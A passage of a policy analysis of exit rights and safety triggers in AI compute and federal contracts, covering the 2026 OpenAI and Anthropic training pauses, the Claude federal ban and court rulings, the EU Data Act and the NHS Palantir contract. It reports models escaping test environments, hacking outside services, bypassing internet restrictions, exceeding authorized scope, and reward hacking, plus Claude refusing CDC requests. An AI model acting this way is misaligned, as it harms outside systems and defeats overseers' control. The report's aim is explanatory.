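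2. An outside laboratory chosen by both companies runs the test every six months and before each major release. If the developer misses a test, the model counts as having failed.
3. The laboratory may examine the model with and without its safeguards, and may read the developer's incident records. The cloud company learns only whether the model passed.
4. After a failure, the developer must stop running that model on the rented machines. It may suspend half its payments and half its capacity for six months, and it takes and pays for that capacity at the end of the contract instead. If it still has no safe use for the suspended half after six months, it may give it up for a fee that covers costs the cloud company cannot recover from other customers.
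5. The laboratory earns the same fee whatever it finds. The developer may not rent replacement capacity during the suspension, so it can't use a failed test to move to a cheaper supplier. The companies must publish any change to these terms before it takes effect.

The suspension would delay $500 million of payments by about four years. At 10% interest, the delay costs the cloud company about $158 million if it can't rent out the idle machines. With a one-in-ten chance of a failed test, the expected cost is about $16 million, less than 1% of a year's payments. The cloud company would need enough cash to pay its own lenders on time, so it might reasonably charge more than $16 million.

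A hospital buying AI software would instead need a safer version at no extra cost and enough time to move its work. In May 2026, Musk's AI company gave about two weeks' notice before retiring eight Grok models. According to Willison, one customer complained that he had just spent time and money moving to one of them. That was an ordinary product change, but a sudden withdrawal for safety reasons would leave customers with the same problem.

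### Paying for bad news

The strongest objection to safety triggers is that a party that loses money when a fault is found has a reason not to look for one. The invented contract only partly resolves this problem. Suppose withdrawing the model would cost the developer $3 billion in sales. The suspension is worth only about $158 million to the developer, because it still has to pay later, so finding the fault would leave it about $2.8 billion worse off. With a one-in-ten chance of failure, an honest test would cost it about $280 million on average. If it could choose, it would do better to skip the test, unless it expected an undiscovered fault to cost it more than $2.8 billion in lawsuits and lost customers.

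Compulsory tests remove that choice, but the developer can still avoid learning much. It could train the model to pass the named test, do no research on dangers the test doesn't cover, or keep staff worries out of the incident records. A safety trigger gives the developer an incentive to understate the model's ability, the opposite of Nadella's fear that OpenAI would use benchmarks to overstate it.

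A right like the one Musk described would further discourage a developer from reporting a dangerous result, because the developer could lose its computers as well as its sales. A trigger that reduces the developer's payments works better, as long as the reduction isn't too large. If a failed test cancelled the whole contract without a fee, a developer paying more than the market price might want to fail.

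However much relief the contract grants, at least one company will prefer a particular result, so neither should control the test. Governments solved this more easily when they bought vaccines, by making some payments depend on a regulator's approval. The United States has no regulator that must approve a general-purpose AI model before a company sells it, so companies that want a safety trigger would have to choose and pay for their own independent evaluator.

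## The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 because of safety problems, although no known term in their compute contracts reduced what they owed during the pauses. So a developer can pause for a few weeks while still owing money for computers. But these pauses probably cost the companies little, because the machines had other work to do. A year-long pause, or the withdrawal of a popular model, would have been a much harder test of this.

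| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
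| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, longer for some |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training for a new model | More than a month |

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, such as fixing software, and learns from its scores. The model practices using software tools to take actions, so a poorly isolated training system can let it act on the real internet.

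### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs that let its most advanced models execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each kind of work before resuming it.

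OpenAI announced the wider pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. Besides the Hugging Face attack, it cited rapid progress in its own research and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, seemed likely to reach "Critical". OpenAI's safety policy uses that level for models that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

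According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place. Four days later it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The second pause began on 20 September, after an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools with little supervision, bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed on 1 October.

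OpenAI also shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal). Shelving a model doesn't leave computers idle, because they can train or run something else.

The September incident raises the question of whether OpenAI restarted too soon in August. After the Hugging Face attack, it cut some connections between its training systems and the internet but kept others for metrics, logging and authentication. It later had AI agents attack its own systems, and they found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI could have done a similar test before restarting the large run.

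There is also evidence in OpenAI's favor. The September incident was caused by a configuration error that a longer pause might not have revealed, and the attacking agents found no easy way to reach the internet undetected by OpenAI's monitors. An outsider cannot tell whether the company made an honest mistake or was too eager to use machines it was paying for.

By late October OpenAI was training its most advanced models without internet access, and it planned to continue until it had adequate safeguards. It had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. The lasting change has been in how OpenAI trains its models, and it has not announced any cut in the amount of training.

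### Anthropic's partial pauses

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual safeguards for the tests, and an outside company's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. In response, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

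During the pause it built software to detect models that try to escape. By 31 August it had resumed most reinforcement learning, but some of the riskier tasks were still on hold pending staff review or better detection software.

Anthropic had also intervened in February, when it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. In a separate security effort, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. That effort mainly used engineers' time, which a compute contract does not cover.

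The longest known delay is in Anthropic's prospectus, which says the company put off the initial training of an advanced new model by more than a month to improve protections against theft, as The Indian Express (2026) reports. Theft is a safety problem because anyone who has a copy of a model can train it to stop refusing requests. Delaying a run is simpler than stopping it halfway because the developer has no partly trained model to secure.

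These steps fell well short of a general halt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. The two companies differed less than this suggests, because both stopped the work they considered riskiest and continued the rest.

### What the computers did instead

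Neither company has said how much computing capacity its pauses freed. According to the newsletter The Deep View, Sam Altman told TIME that OpenAI had moved a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to monitoring and to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. The TIME article, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), also describes a shift of resources towards safety. Smaller training runs and evaluations also continued.

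The safety work also needs a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. Business Standard reports that the company also spent a vast amount on the agents that attacked its own systems.

A developer can also use the freed machines to serve paying customers. Anthropic runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. It can change this split because the same chips can do both jobs. Reinforcement learning resembles serving customers, since the model spends much of the time producing answers. Engineers would still have to load different software and check that the service is reliable, but Anthropic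 would not need a new contract.

Customers were waiting for that capacity. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. Its service for software developers was up 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026). That is nearly 23 hours of downtime, whereas the usual standard for cloud companies would allow about 13 minutes. OpenAI was also short of compute and closed its video app, Sora, partly to free machines for coding and business products.

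Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 give a rough idea of what a short pause might cost. The company spent an average of about $459 million every two weeks on compute for training, research and internal use. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in about $6.84 of revenue. If a two-week pause freed a quarter of the training, research and internal capacity, worth about $115 million, and the freed machines earned a fifth as much per dollar, they would bring in about $157 million.

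The pause would also delay the next model by two weeks. If that model would raise revenue by 10%, the delay would cost about $126 million in sales, so the pause would roughly pay for itself. The quarter, the fifth and the 10% are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If no customer wanted the extra capacity, Anthropic would lose the full $126 million.

Over six months, both sums would be about thirteen times larger, but the extra sales would be harder to make because customers would not keep queuing for an ageing model. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. thezvi considers this slow for the company and attributes it partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic considers more capable models essential to attracting customers. The main harm from a long training pause would therefore be lost customers, and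 idle machines would matter less until demand fell.

New supply could also make pausing more expensive. Anthropic has warned that its profit margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to support it. With some machines already unused for lack of customers, a training pause would leave more of them idle.

### Withdrawing a model that customers use

A company loses sales as soon as it withdraws a model. If Anthropic had spent two weeks without the models that earned half its revenue, it would have lost about $630 million in sales at first-half rates. The withdrawal would have freed machines that cost about $92 million to run over that time, but Anthropic would still have had to pay for most of them. Customers who switched to another Claude model would have reduced the loss.

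Some customers might never return. The Decoder reports that David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, moved to OpenAI because of Anthropic's outages even though he preferred Anthropic's model. A customer that has rebuilt its software around a rival's model has little reason to switch back when the withdrawn one becomes available again.

Anthropic withdrew two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, but only because a US government order forced it to. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic said it had to disable both for every customer to comply (statement quoted in Willison, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to a post reproduced in Willison (2026).

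The withdrawal lasted about two and a half weeks. Anthropic showed that it can switch off an advanced model for everyone at short notice, and customers could still use its other models. Because the government ordered it, the withdrawal is weak evidence of whether the company would accept such a loss voluntarily. None of the pauses that OpenAI or Anthropic chose to make took a model away from the general public.

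### If-then commitments

Both companies had earlier adopted policies in which they promised to stop under stated conditions. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls such promises if-then commitments. Under these commitments, if a model has a particular dangerous ability, the developer must delay releasing or developing it until particular protections are in place.

The paper's main example is a model that could guide someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer could release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not meet these conditions should not even keep the model. Since tests are imperfect, the developer can set the warning level below the dangerous one.

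Such a promise can appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. People who expect the danger soon get protections, and those who doubt it will ever come give up little beyond the cost of testing. The promise also helps developers plan, because they can estimate when a model will reach the threshold and prepare the protections by then. They could use the same estimate to choose break dates in their compute contracts.

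In 2024 the promises varied in strength. OpenAI's policy barred further development of any model that still scored "critical", the level above "high", after safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause development and release as needed to keep its protections ahead of its models. Google's policy let it either pause or adopt extra procedures, such as more precise tests.

An if-then commitment resembles a safety trigger in a contract, but the developer normally runs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the promise. OpenAI broadly followed the if-then approach with Astra when it suspected a dangerous ability, held back work until it had stronger protections, and then continued. However, OpenAI decided for itself when the protections were good enough, and another of its agents got around its internet restrictions within three weeks of that announcement.

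OpenAI has also said, in an essay calling for broader interventions, that it will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (OpenAI). This promise is weaker than the 2024 policy because "as needed" sets no threshold that an outsider could check.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause alone

Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause training in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It had pledged to pause if its models' abilities exceeded its capacity to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

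Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one developer does little good if the others keep going, and may do harm if the less careful ones take the lead. In August it distinguished between pacing within a company and pacing across the industry. Pacing within a company means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, which Anthropic said it was already doing. Pacing across the industry requires companies and governments to coordinate in a way that others can verify, and Anthropic said the world would benefit from such a system as soon as possible.

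One objection to a promise to pause only with a significant lead is that it would rarely apply, because the leading developers are usually close together. It would be least likely to apply in a tight race, when companies are most tempted to take risks. After reading the prospectus, Thezvi concluded that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not otherwise slow down unilaterally. Thezvi also thinks the prospectus understates Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, so the company may do more than it has promised.

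The year's events give some support to both sides. OpenAI paused alone for two weeks in August without obviously falling behind, and Anthropic struggled to compete with it commercially in the same quarter. It therefore seems that one company can pause briefly without losing its position, which weakens the case for dropping the pledge entirely. But two weeks is too short to test Anthropic's argument, which concerns a pause long enough for a rival to build a better model.

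After dropping its pledge, Anthropic also delayed a major training run by more than a month, so a company can pause without having promised to. A promise would matter most when managers did not want to pause. It would also let rivals and governments know in advance when the company would stop, which they can't learn from a private decision.

### How long the money would last

Both companies could still expand when the pauses came. OpenAI joined a data-centre project of about eight gigawatts in Ohio while it was slowing its training, according to its *Pacing our model development*. OpenAI evidently did not expect the pause to reduce its long-term need for computers. It said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", but gave no figure.

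Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, far more than it needed to get through a month's delay. A company with little cash and loan payments due might have decided differently on the same evidence. Outsiders also know only about the pauses that companies disclosed. A developer that saw similar warning signs but continued because it could not afford to stop would have had no reason to announce that.

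A longer interruption would strain Anthropic's finances more. If the company permanently withdrew models that earn half its revenue, its five largest compute deals, once delivered, would cost about $69 billion a year more than its remaining sales would bring in at the third-quarter pace. The cash it held in June would then last a little under two years.

If Anthropic also left the SpaceXAI agreements, the same cash would last about four years. This estimate leaves out salaries, smaller suppliers, the cost of the notice period and any new money from investors. The right to leave made little difference to the pauses of 2026, but in a long interruption it could double the time before Anthropic ran out of cash.

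## Exit rights in US federal contracts and the removal of Claude

AI developers can rarely leave their compute contracts early, but the US government can end almost any contract it signs, for its own reasons and at low cost. In February 2026 President Trump went beyond that right and ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Several agencies blocked Claude the same day. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove it and apparently had not finished by late September.

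The order came after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person directing them. No failed test prompted it, so the episode is almost no evidence of whether officials would leave a contract because of a safety finding, though it is good evidence of how hard it is to remove an AI model from government.

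### How termination for convenience works

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for government purchasing, supplies standard termination clauses for federal contracts. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), the process runs as follows:

1. The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, decides that ending all or part of the work is in the government's interest. The officer sends the supplier a notice stating what will end and when. The clause sets no minimum notice period.
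2. The supplier stops that work and cancels the subcontracts for it, but completes anything the government has kept.
3. The supplier lists leftover materials within 120 days and tries to sell them if the officer asks. The proceeds reduce what the government owes.
4. The supplier has a year to propose a settlement. It can recover its costs for the work it did, a reasonable profit on that work and the expense of closing the contract.

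Suppose a supplier has a $10 million contract, expects to spend $8 million and hopes to make $2 million in profit. The government ends the contract halfway, when the supplier has spent $4 million. The supplier recovers the $4 million, about $1 million of profit and perhaps $200,000 in closing expenses, which are in effect the government's break fee. It loses the other $1 million of profit.

A private customer that broke the same contract would normally owe the lost profit too, because a court would try to put the supplier where it would have been had the customer kept its promise. The government breaks no promise by ending the contract, because the supplier accepted the clause when it signed. The rule grew out of wartime purchasing, when peace could leave the government with huge orders for weapons it no longer needed. SamSearch (2026), a guide to federal contracting, lists the belief that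 the clause guarantees lost profits as a common mistake. Suppliers can raise their prices to cover the risk, so the government may still pay something for the right to end the contract.

Leaving an AI subscription can be cheaper still. Agencies buy most AI software as a commercial product. Under the FAR's clause for commercial products, the government pays the supplier for the share of the work completed, plus reasonable charges caused by the termination. For services that need little preparation, contracting officers can use the Code of Federal Regulations' *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Services) (Short Form)* (2016), under which the government pays only for services already provided.

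The government is rewriting the whole FAR, but the right to terminate remains in force. Nearly all agencies already use interim versions of the new text, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The proposals published in September give no date for final rules. The June proposal keeps termination for convenience but gives suppliers only 90 days to propose a settlement, according to Mondaq's *Unpacking FAR Case 2026-007*.

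Another proposal would remove a general five-year limit on contract length, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026). A longer contract is less risky if the buyer can end it at any time, but it can still deepen the buyer's dependence on one supplier, because staff have more years to build their work around the product.

### The rules for buying AI

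An agency that ends a contract still needs a replacement for the product. The White House budget office (OMB) tried to make replacement easier with memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It told agencies to consider data portability (whether they can move their data elsewhere) and interoperability (whether products from different suppliers work together) "to avoid significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor".

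OMB expects agencies to think about lock-in from planning until the contract closes, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Example Automation + AI Policies, Standards + Guidance*. That timing is sensible because a supplier has little reason to promise help with leaving once the agency depends on it. OMB's M-25-22 replaced a 2024 memorandum and applies to purchases agencies began from October 2025 onward. It excludes national security systems, so it did not cover the Pentagon's most sensitive uses of Claude.

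In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order against what he called "woke AI", and in December 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, which told agencies how to apply it. New contracts for large language models such as Claude must require the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. If a supplier breaks the contract and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for decommissioning the model.

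In the $10 million example, suppose removing the model costs the agency $500,000. After a termination for convenience, the agency would pay that itself, plus the supplier's $200,000 of closing expenses. If it terminated because the supplier broke these rules, it could charge the supplier the $500,000. The executive order does not define decommissioning costs, so the two sides could disagree about whether they include retraining staff or testing a replacement.

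This charge makes it cheaper for an agency to end a contract over a safety problem only if the problem is also a breach. A truthful and neutral model might still help someone attack a computer network, so an agency that wants the supplier to pay in that case would have to write safety requirements into the contract.

### The dispute over permitted uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the Pentagon do more with Claude than ordinary customers could, including offensive cyber operations, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had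 no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

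The Pentagon believed the government should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Officials also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and people might die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

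As evidence, the government cited an occasion in 2025 when Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This is weak evidence about the versions built for national security, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The general worry that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses is more reasonable. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, makes this argument.

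On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it did not, he would label the company a supply chain risk and bar it from government work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all agencies to stop using its products immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government still needed Anthropic's cooperation to leave safely. Hegseth said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help.

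### How long removal took

British officials have left unused their right to leave the NHS data platform contract, but many US agencies acted on Trump's order within a week. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded what they did:

| Agency | Action | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended Claude on USAi, a shared AI platform for agencies | 27 February |
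| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | 27 February |
| Health and Human Services | Told staff to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives | 2 March |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | 3 March |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models from its systems | By the end of that week |
| Pentagon | Ordered removal from all its systems within 180 days | 5 March |

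The civilian agencies could move quickly because many of them used Claude as one tool among several, so they could block a website and tell staff to use another chatbot. The government's lawyers described the agencies' actions as "internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models". The State Department moved its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Reuters, although that model was almost a year old.

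A fast shutdown can still be badly planned. The health department began cutting off Claude before it told staff to find out which work depended on the model. With an exit plan, the department would have known this in advance. An agency leaving because of a dangerous fault might have to accept such disruption, but Claude had not suddenly become more dangerous in February.

An agency can block a model without ending the contract for it. Months later, the government argued in court that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. Some agencies stopped using Claude well before they formally settled their relationship with the company.

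Removal was harder at the Pentagon, which used Claude on classified systems and inside products made by other companies. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting. Pentagon staff and outside cloud companies also test each new Claude model before the Pentagon uses it. If replacement models face similar checks, the Pentagon needs time to approve them as well as to remove Claude. Using a supplier that already has clearance can save much of the approval time.

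The 180-day period ended around 1 September. On 26 September, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that a new court ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude. This suggests the removal was unfinished after more than six months, although the lawsuits may have slowed it.

Some contractors had a further problem because they had used Claude to build products for the government, and the code it wrote stays in a product after the model is removed. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on such work and might have to re-engineer products to keep Pentagon contracts. They also reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. One Anthropic partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

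The known cost figures cover Anthropic's losses, not what agencies and contractors spent replacing Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%. It also expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so most of the expected loss would come from other business.

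Officials could remove one Anthropic model quickly, but they still wanted the company's products. Other parts of the government were meanwhile adopting its newer model, Mythos. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA started using it in April. Pentagon officials had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, and on 4 March one wrote that the two sides were "very close".

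### What the courts decided

The California court blocked the government-wide ban on 26 March and ruled against most of it on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, and had done so without a fair process. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier and to end its contracts lawfully. That freedom did not extend to forbidding other companies from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

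But Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The law at issue in Lin's case allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier because "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic challenged the designation under the second law in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

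In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, though the wider ban remained blocked (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions, but considered them irrelevant under this law. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

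The California case had produced evidence that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The appeals court majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could supply altered updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That reasoning could apply to any AI supplier that trains safeguards into its models, if the government sees those safeguards as an obstacle to national security work.

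The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. A permanent injunction still blocks the wider ban, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November, the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

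### Exit as pressure to drop safeguards

Anthropic wanted the safeguards, and the Pentagon could threaten to leave unless the company dropped them. A right to leave is usually seen as a way to protect the buyer from an unsafe supplier, but here it gave the buyer leverage against safeguards. The threat was credible because the Pentagon had alternatives. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the ban.

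An ordinary termination would have put only modest pressure on Anthropic, because the Pentagon agreement was worth an average of $100 million a year, well under 1% of its sales. A small company that depended on one government customer might have given in. The threatened boycott by contractors was much more dangerous, and the courts' protection against such a boycott matters more to a supplier's independence than any limit on termination for convenience.

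Anthropic kept its two limits despite the boycott threat, so this kind of pressure does not always work. But rivals saw the consequences of its refusal. A supplier that expects the same treatment may decide not to propose a safeguard, and outsiders would never learn of that decision.

Thayer points out that a company remains free to decline the government's business. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the Pentagon coerced Anthropic by choosing another supplier. It is less reassuring about safety, because the work would then go to a company with fewer objections. The government could reduce the pressure on suppliers by setting the same minimum safeguards for all of them, so that switching would not get it a less restricted model. Hegseth did the reverse in January 2026 by ordering the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" wording in all its AI contracts.

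The two sides were also arguing about different questions. Elected officials have a strong claim to decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Whether Claude can reliably carry out a particular operation is a technical question, and independent tests could have helped answer it. A contract could leave the choice of operations to the Pentagon while letting either side suspend a use that fails an agreed test.

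### The EU right to switch cloud providers

The European Union gives cloud customers an exit right of their own under the Data Act, a regulation that has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers private companies as well as public bodies, and the customer does not need to show that the provider did anything wrong. The main rules are:

| Stage | Limit |
|---|---|
| Notice to the provider | No more than two months |
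| Transition to another provider or the customer's own computers | No more than 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible |
| Time to retrieve data afterwards | At least 30 days |
| Switching charges | No more than the provider's direct costs until 12 January 2027, and nothing from that date |

Suppose a hospital gives notice on 1 February 2027. The notice period ends by 1 April and the transition by 1 May. If the provider can justify needing the full seven months, the transition could last until 1 November. During the transition, the provider must help the hospital and keep the service running. The hospital can also extend the transition once if it needs longer.

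A provider may still charge a penalty when a customer leaves a fixed-term contract early, because the act's ban on switching charges, which include fees for moving data out, does not cover early termination penalties. The act also forbids contractual obstacles to switching, so a penalty equal to every remaining payment might be unlawful, but the act sets no maximum. A US agency that terminates for convenience can better predict what it will owe.

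A provider may still charge for switching if it built most of a service's main features for one customer and does not sell the service widely. None of the switching rules apply to test versions that a customer uses for a limited time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter duties for some older contracts, covering customized services and smaller providers. Parliament and the member states would have to approve those changes before they took effect.

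The Data Act probably covers AI software that a customer uses through the cloud, but not a lease of physical chips like Anthropic's with Broadcom. A European AI developer renting ordinary cloud capacity could use the Act to leave a long contract, though it might face a large penalty. The Act's exit rights do not depend on a safety finding, so a customer can give notice without proving that a model is dangerous.

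A customer that switches AI models can take the data it entered and the answers the system gave, but the provider may keep its own trade secrets, which could include a model it adapted for that customer. The new model may also answer the same question differently. A hospital would have to test the new answers before relying on them, and if testing took more than 30 days, it could use its right to extend the transition.

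## The break clause in the NHS data platform contract

Several US agencies blocked Claude within a week of Trump's order. England's National Health Service (NHS) had about three years to prepare for the date when it could leave its data platform contract, but a government review reportedly found too little time left to switch. On 16 November 2026 ministers announced that they would keep the supplier, the US software company Palantir, until March 2029.

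The dispute is more about value for money and public trust than AI safety. Critics doubt the platform's benefits, fear that the NHS will come to depend on one company, and object to Palantir's work for the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement. The review was a routine step before the contract's first term ended, not a response to a failed safety test. But a health service leaving because of a dangerous fault would also need a replacement, which would take just as long to find.

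### What the NHS agreed to

The Federated Data Platform connects information that hospitals hold in separate systems, so that staff can see, for example, which patients need surgery and which operating theatres are free. NHS trusts are organisations that run hospitals or other services. Each participating trust has its own version of the platform, and so does the national body, NHS England, as Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for MPs.

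Palantir and four partners won the contract in November 2023. It is worth up to £330 million over seven years, but NHS England committed to only the first three, from March 2024 to March 2027. NHS England could then extend the contract three times, by two years, one year and one year, to March 2031, according to its *Contract explainer*.

NHS England's 2023 tender notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, offered a contract of five years plus two optional one-year extensions, at an estimated £480 million. The final terms gave NHS England its first chance to leave two years earlier than it had originally planned.

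The £330 million is a ceiling. In the award notice, which the data company Tussell reproduces, NHS England wrote that the value "is not a committed amount" and that it pays for services as it uses them. This is close to the opposite of a take-or-pay contract. The main obstacle to leaving in 2027 was that hospitals had started to rely on the software, rather than any money owed to Palantir.

Between those dates, NHS England can also suspend or terminate the contract where necessary to deal with legal, data-governance or other operational problems, according to a minister's written answer, UK Parliament's *NHS*. Those grounds might cover a dangerous fault in an AI tool, but the minister did not say how serious the fault would have to be.

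### Break clause or extension?

The 2027 date was an extension option rather than a break clause. A break clause ends a contract that would otherwise continue. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the health minister Preet Kaur Gill agreed with the MP Ben Coleman that this contract would end unless the government chose to extend it. Powell notes that people often call the choice not to extend "the break clause", but the contract had no true break clause at that date, so the government's decision in November was to take up an extension.

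The notice rule blurs the distinction between a break clause and an extension option. Ayub Bhayat, who runs the platform for NHS England, told the committee that NHS England had to give Palantir 90 days' notice if it was not extending. Under a simple extension option, a buyer can leave at the end of the term by doing nothing, but NHS England had to give notice to be sure of leaving. That may be why people kept calling the provision a "break clause".

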